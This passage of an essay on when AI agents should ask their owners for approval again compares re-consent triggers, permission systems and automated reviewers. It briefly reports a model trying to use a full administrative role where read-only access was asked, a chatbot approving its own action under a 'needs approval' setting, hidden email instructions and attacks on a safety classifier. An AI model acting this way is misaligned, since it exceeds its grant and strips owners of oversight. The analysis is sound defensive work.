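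The expectation that the request is reasonable may be the hardest to change, because people learn it from the harmless prompts they have already approved. If people accept dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate, they will accept a request about a material change out of the same habit when it looks like an everyday prompt. Such a request should look different and compare the new ability with what the owner approved before. For the June change, it could read, "In January you let this tool read and move your messages. It can now also send messages in your name."

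A supplier could test requests to approve a change to an assistant much as Anthropic tested requests to approve single commands. After volunteers had used the assistant for a few months, the supplier could ask them to approve a change they clearly wouldn't want and count how many accepted. It would never make the change.

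## When to ask again: the triggers compared

Even a clear request is useless if it arrives after the assistant has sent the email. An application therefore needs a trigger, which is the event or condition that makes it ask the owner again. There are six main candidates:

- a fixed expiry date;
- any change to a tool definition;
- an increase in what the agent can access;
- a change that someone judges material;
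- behaviour outside the agent's earlier pattern;
- a rule that the owner chose in advance.

Browsers and phones have used several of these for years, so there is some evidence of what they catch and what they cost.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date is the easiest trigger to build, because nobody has to detect a change. If the January approval lasted a year, the email assistant would ask again the following January, seven months after it sent the reply. A one-month limit would bring up the new sending ability sooner. But in most months the tool wouldn't have changed, and owners would learn to click through the questions.

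Expiry dates cover slow changes in the owner's life, which comparing software can't detect. For example, a mailbox can gradually fill with medical results without triggering any event that an application could detect.

On Android, Google Play Protect removes permissions from apps that nobody has opened for a few months, as Sutrich describes in *Apps can no longer abuse permissions on old Android phones*. Users lose little, because they had already stopped using the app. Under the same rule, the assistant's permission to read mail would never lapse, because the mailbox owner uses the assistant every day. Access to the payment account might lapse if the owner connected it in May to ask about spending and then forgot it.

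Without a rule of this kind, permissions tend only to grow. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* covers 21 agent products as of April 2026 and finds that "always allow" choices keep expanding agents' permissions, with no principled way to reduce them again.

Dates also work well as triggers for software. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), an 89-day study of a directory of MCP servers, finds that rechecking servers according to how much they changed in the past misses too many changes. It recommends combining fingerprints with regular sweeps. A computer can run a sweep every night and involve the owner only if it finds a change.

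### Any change to a definition

An application that pins the mail tool's definition would ask for approval again after the June change, however the supplier worded it. The burden of these requests depends on how often suppliers edit their tools, which they do often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that suppliers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and withdrawn another 22.1% by the latest versions.

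Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, counted how often different rules would have prompted a user to approve an existing tool again. They installed 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and compared each tool with its previous version.

| When the application asks again | Requests |
|---|---|
| After any change to the definition | 2,004 |
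| After any change to the list of inputs | 1,197 |
| When the new inputs allow, or might allow, something the old ones didn't | 645 |
| When calls written for the old version might stop working | 617 |

Of the 2,004 requests, 807 concerned only a reworded title or description. An application could skip those, at the risk of missing a rewording that changes how the model uses the tool.

The last two rules impose nearly the same burden but catch very different changes. One checks whether old calls still work, which is how programmers often judge an update. It would have let through 412 changes that gave agents new options and left the old calls working, all without a new approval request. The other rule checks for new options and would have triggered a request for every one of those changes.

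These figures count tools, and an application could combine several changes from one release into a single question. Servers also varied greatly. Official ones accounted for only 109 of the 2,004 requests, so an owner who uses a few stable tools would see far fewer questions than one who uses popular third-party servers. The sample wasn't random and excluded remote servers.

Few applications ask for approval again at all. Ameur and colleagues examined eight MCP products in September 2026 by running four and reading the code or documentation of the others. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked again when a tool's inputs widened. Microsoft's code editor VS Code, for instance, identifies a tool by its name, so an approval still applies after the inputs change. The eight didn't include ChatGPT's workspace snapshots, which do hold back edited definitions.

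An outside reviewer can't rely on the public MCP registry to find changes in tool definitions either. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that none of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition. Someone has to fetch each definition from the server and keep a copy.

### An increase in access

Asking for approval again only when an agent's access increases avoids interrupting users over minor changes such as spelling corrections. Chrome has long treated browser extensions this way. According to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, Chrome compares the warnings for the permissions a user has already granted with those the updated extension would need. If the update adds a warning, Chrome disables the extension and notifies the user, who can accept the new permissions and turn it back on. Google's *Permission warning guidelines* describe the same rule for developers.

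Chrome compares warnings instead of permissions, so an extension can gain some permissions without the user being asked again. Permissions that Google considers relatively harmless, such as storing data, have no warning. Others are covered by a permission the user has already granted. For example, an extension that can read the browsing history can start using the list of most-visited sites without asking, since the history already reveals them.

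Chrome also keeps past grants. If an extension drops a permission in version 2 and requests it again in version 3, Chrome doesn't prompt users who accepted it with version 1. Under the same rule, someone who let an assistant send mail two years ago would get no prompt if the assistant lost that ability and later regained it.

Disabling the extension protects people who ignore notices, but the developer can lose many users. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock reports losing 50,000 users in a few days after an update that needed control over websites' access to cookies, cameras and microphones. On an average day, about 700 people uninstalled the extension. Some of the lost users presumably read the warning and refused, while others may never have answered it. A developer who expects such losses has a reason to request every permission at the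 start, which makes the first approval broader than it needs to be.

Google's *Permissions on Android* explains that Android groups closely related permissions to minimise the dialogs users see when an app requests them. Once a user has granted one permission in a group, an update can add others from that group without a prompt. When Google brought groups to its app store, it told users they "won't need to manually approve individual permissions updates" within a group they had accepted, according to SecurityWeek.

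*Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) found that, of 2.24 million Android apps with more than one version, 17% had at some point added a permission from a group they already used. The researchers also updated test apps on phones running Android 16, and in all nine permission groups the system granted the extra permission without a dialog or notice. The 17% figure covers what apps requested, so it doesn't show how many users were affected. For about 23% of the apps that added permissions, the versions before and after the addition also came from different app stores.

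The main example from Akanji and colleagues closely resembles the email assistant. An app has permission to read text messages so it can pick up login codes. An update adds permission to send messages, and Android grants it silently because both permissions belong to the SMS group. They counted 1,057 additions of this kind.

Google could reply that the user approved the whole group, since the permission dialog refers to the group (*Request runtime permissions*). But someone who grants access to an app that reads login codes could reasonably take the request to be about reading. Google also warns developers that permissions can move between groups without notice, so approving a group doesn't settle what the app may do.

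Google has separated some permissions whose risks differ. Since Android 10, an app allowed to use the phone's location while open has to request background access separately. Android 9 moved call logs into their own permission group. By 2020, silent additions in the SMS and call-log groups had fallen by 80% from their 2017 level, although Google had also restricted which apps in its store could use those permissions.

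For the mailbox, the application would miss the June change if a single "email" permission covered both reading and sending, so it needs a separate permission for each. Checking only the assistant's access token could also miss the change, because the token may have allowed sending since January, before the mail tool began to use that access.

Ameur and colleagues' rule, which produced 645 requests, applies the same idea to a tool's inputs. In one real case, a tool that ran commands gained an input called `shell`, which let the agent choose the program that interprets them. All the old calls still worked, but a user's rules about which commands were safe might no longer hold. The researchers checked changes by hand and found at least 76, about 12% of the 645 requests, that gave agents control over something important, such as where data goes. Many of the other requests would probably have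 seemed unnecessary to users, though the study didn't ask any.

The rule also misses some changes that pinning would catch. A supplier can change what a tool does while narrowing its inputs or rewording its description, and software that checks only for wider inputs would accept the update.

A notice is less disruptive than a block. Akanji and colleagues built an app that reported each silently added permission, and on one phone with 214 apps it produced 23 notices in 96 days, or about one every four days. Few people would find that a burden. But the notices came after Android had granted the permission, which is too late if the new permission lets an assistant send mail.

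### Changes judged material

A person judging whether a change is material can consider things that a comparison of definitions leaves out. They might notice that the payment account made the assistant's access to bills more serious, or that the company behind the new model has a poor reputation.

Google's app store, for example, requires developers to use sensitive data only as users consented to, and to "obtain new consent for other purposes". A developer can break this rule without adding a permission or changing any definition. However, the developer is the first to judge whether a purpose is new, and a developer who would lose users by asking has a strong reason to decide that it isn't.

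An independent person could judge instead, but software is cheaper, and Yan tested how well a language model does part of this job. The model read each tool's name, description and inputs and labelled what the tool could do, such as spend, send or delete. It agreed with human readers about the main action for 90% of 100 tools it hadn't seen. When Yan simulated rules that forbade each type of action, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools the rules should have stopped. Yan also tested the model repeatedly on ten deliberately difficult tools, and it labelled the action inconsistently for five of them.

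A model like this could sort thousands of edits and pass the doubtful ones to a person. It would be unreliable for final decisions about materiality, because it has no information about the owner's reasons and its only input is the definition, which a dishonest supplier can write to be misleading.

### Behaviour outside the earlier pattern

An application can also monitor what the agent does. When the assistant has spent five months filing newsletters, its first attempt to send a message or make a payment is unusual, whether the cause is a new definition, a new model or an instruction hidden in an email. If the application checks before the action takes effect, the owner can still stop it. This is the only trigger that would respond to a new model's behaviour even if nobody knew about the model.

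This works only if the earlier pattern was acceptable. If the assistant had opened every message in the mailbox since January, opening every message in June would look normal. Gradual change is also hard to detect when the application keeps updating its baseline for normal behavior.

An application may not detect the behaviour that matters either. The agent called `postmark-mcp` in the same way before and after the tool began copying emails to a stranger, so a record of the agent's calls would have looked normal. A monitor on the mail service might have detected the extra recipient.

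Harmless new behaviour causes the most unnecessary questions. When people change jobs, plan weddings or go on holiday, their assistants will do new things. Yan suggests a narrower use of past behaviour. After the owner repeatedly approves messages to one person, the application proposes a rule for that recipient, which applies only if the owner confirms it. Messages to new recipients still need approval.

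### Rules chosen in advance

Owners can decide when to be asked, as people do under meta-consent. Company administrators already do this for Android apps. In Google's managed version of its app store, they can keep an app approved whatever new permissions it requests, or have the store remove it until they approve it again. Under the stricter setting, they must review the app again even when the developer removes a permission.

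Yan tested such rules with ordinary users in the simulated day described earlier. People who set rules for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action and 54% for those who saw only the actions a model passed on to them. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rules group and the group that decided on every action was statistically reliable. Yan added some people to the rules group after the original random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

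The rules did little because most postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Participants then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead did so under an "allow" rule. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two overreaching actions without blocking anything useful, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

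The participants' choices were understandable, because they didn't know what cases would come up and the four broad categories left little room for a more exact rule. A rule such as "reply to existing clients, but ask before writing to anyone new" would settle more cases in advance. Still, the study is a reason not to treat "ask" as the safe middle option, because its value depends entirely on how carefully the person answers later.

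Rules also need to be reversible. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals, published between 2024 and 2026, for letting users set an agent's permissions. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two other proposals adjusted their rules based on what users clicked, but did not let users prevent or undo the changes. Michael and Roesner criticise such designs for assuming that one decision applies to all future circumstances.

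The researchers also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These mostly let users revise their permissions, but Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer, didn't let users take back access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but a reopened session still had it. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, the researchers couldn't set any permission rules.

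### The six triggers on the email assistant

| Trigger | Catches by June | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry after a year | Nothing | Every change until next January | Questions about tools that haven't changed |
| Any change to a definition | The mail tool's new ability to send | The new models; the mailbox and payment account together | Questions about trivial edits |
| An increase in access | Sending, if the application separates it from reading | The new models; new uses of old access | Lost users, and suppliers who request too much at the start |
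| A change judged material | Sending; the mailbox and payment account together; perhaps the new models | Anything the supplier hides | A reviewer's time and mistakes |
| Unusual behaviour | The first reply and the first payment | Gradual change, and excessive reading since January | Questions about harmless new tasks |
| A rule chosen in advance | Sending and paying, if the owner's rules covered them | Whatever the owner didn't foresee | Writing the rules, and answering later if they say "ask" |

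Several triggers can be combined without asking the owner separate questions for each. Software could compare definitions continuously and prompt the owner only when access increases or a reviewer considers a change material. A check for unusual behaviour could catch what the comparison missed, and unused permissions could expire without a question.

None of the triggers would reliably detect a remote server that secretly starts keeping copies of the mail it handles. An expiry date would eventually prompt the application to ask the owner again, but the application would have no information about the copying to show the owner.

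### How good a filter has to be

All the narrower triggers reduce the number of questions the owner is asked, but they may leave out one that matters. A simple model shows when the reduction is worth that risk.

Let *r* be the share of harmful changes that the filter passes on to the owner, and *d* the share of those that the owner refuses. The owner then stops a share *r* × *d* of all harmful changes. Without a filter, *r* is 1, but *d* may be low because the owner is tired of answering.

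Anthropic's testers blocked 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after fifty or more prompts. If a filter keeps the owner as alert as the testers were early on, the owner blocks 0.17 × *r* of the harmful changes, where *r* is the share the filter flags. This exceeds 0.05 when *r* is above about 29%, so a filter could miss two-thirds of the harmful changes and still do better than asking about everything.

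That result depends on comparing the filter with the most tired reviewers.

| Reviewer who sees every change | Share stopped without a filter | *r* needed for the filter to do better |
|---|---|---|
| Tired, after fifty or more prompts | 5% | Above 29% |
| Average over the whole experiment | 13.6% | Above 80% |
| Still fresh | 17% | Impossible |

A weak filter therefore helps an owner who would otherwise face dozens of questions in a row, but it may harm an owner who would face only a few a year.

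The model applies figures from coding sessions to re-consent requests, but it is doubtful that those figures hold for an owner who gets only a few such requests a year.

The model also assumes that the filter's misses are independent of the person's. In Anthropic's experiment they weren't, because testers did worse on the commands that the classifier missed. A filter like that would mostly withhold cases that people would have approved anyway, which makes filtering look better than it does in the model. Filtering could look worse than it does in the model if the filter withheld changes that any owner would recognise as unwelcome, such as a payment feature that the supplier described misleadingly.

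In Yan's model-assisted group, *r* was 1 because the model passed all seven overreaching actions on to participants. Seeing fewer prompts still didn't make them more careful. But even the full 18 prompts may have been too few to tire anyone, in which case there was no fatigue for the filter to reduce.

Improving *d* can matter more than improving *r*. Even if a filter catches every harmful change, 83% stay in place when the owner refuses only 17% of those they see. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a display organised around the action's consequence raised *d* from 45% to about 76%, mostly because it gave people more facts. Organising the same facts this way had an estimated adjusted effect of 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more.

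The same researchers built a monitor that tracks where an agent's files came from and compares each action with the user's instruction. It flagged 107 of 120 violations (89%) and raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. If people reviewed only the flagged actions, using the best display, they would stop about 68% of the violations (0.89 × 0.76) and have far fewer requests to read. People who reviewed every request stopped 45% with an ordinary prompt and 76% with the best display, which took them about half a minute per request. The 68% estimate combines two separate tests, and half of the requests people saw were unsafe, so real results would probably be lower.

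### Handing the decision to an automated reviewer

If a monitor finds 89% of violations, it may be better to let it block actions itself than to pass the violations to a person who will approve some of them. Hossain and colleagues also tested this. With one agent, the number of successful attacks in 120 runs fell from 52 to 6, and with another from 58 to 7. Each agent completed four fewer of the 120 harmless tasks. But the monitor needs a full record of what the agent has done. When part of the record was missing and the monitor blocked every uncertain case, agents completed only 77% of the harmless tasks.

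This works because the user had already ruled the action out, so blocking it doesn't need a new decision from them. But when the mail tool gains the ability to send, the owner may never have considered whether the agent should send mail. A monitor can detect that sending is outside the January approval, but it can't determine from that approval whether the owner would want it.

Defenders of automated review might compare it to a biobank's ethics committee. Owners needn't examine each action if a competent reviewer does, just as donors don't examine each study. The comparison is fair in one respect, since both kinds of reviewer can check whether something falls within an existing permission. In an example from Anthropic's own use of auto mode, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected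 the mismatch and blocked the attempt. An automated reviewer also checks the action itself, while a committee usually has to rely on the researchers' description of a study.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, a committee is independent, can question researchers and can answer for its decisions. The classifier is designed mainly to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, though it also checks actions against what the user seems to want. A standard based on harm can permit something the owner never approved. For example, a polite, accurate reply to a client harms nobody but goes beyond permission to read and sort.

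Anthropic sets most of the standard. Under its rules, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to outside parties, so users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add prohibitions, which apply even when an employee asks for the action. Customers therefore help set the limits, much like a donor who can add exclusions to a biobank's policy but didn't write it.

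The standard also changes in ways that users can't easily follow. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after Apollo Research's attacks. On a separate set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The revision was clearly an improvement overall, but someone who relied on the old classifier to stop a particular action might no longer have that protection.

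Users may not even know that an automated reviewer is in use. Michael and Roesner found that Claude's chatbot sometimes approved an action by itself under a setting called "Needs approval". In one case it created a draft email without asking, and when they questioned it, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The inference may have been right, and a draft is easy to delete, but users were supposed to decide under that setting, and they could be sure of doing so only by blocking the tool. Automated review was more visible in OpenAI's programming agent Codex, where it was a separate setting, off by default, although users had to turn it on for all of a session's tools or none.

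Whether the first approval can authorise an automated reviewer depends on what the owner agreed to and what the reviewer decides. An owner who knowingly turns on automated review, and can find out what it blocks, has given the reviewer some authority. An owner who allowed an assistant to read and sort mail before the reviewer existed has not, and neither has one who merely closed a notice about a new default.

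Even a reviewer that the owner has knowingly accepted may only apply the approval, unless the owner has clearly given it more authority. It may decide that moving a receipt to a new folder counts as sorting. It may also refuse an action that the approval covers, since a refusal doesn't create a new permission. But it may not decide that the assistant can now answer clients, because that would be giving consent in the owner's place.

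An owner could explicitly grant the wider power, for example by letting the reviewer approve any new feature that only creates drafts. The reviewer would then be applying a broad approval with a stated limit. It would still need the independence that any broad approval requires, and the owner would have to be told if the company changed the reviewer's rules in a way that could alter the owner's decision.
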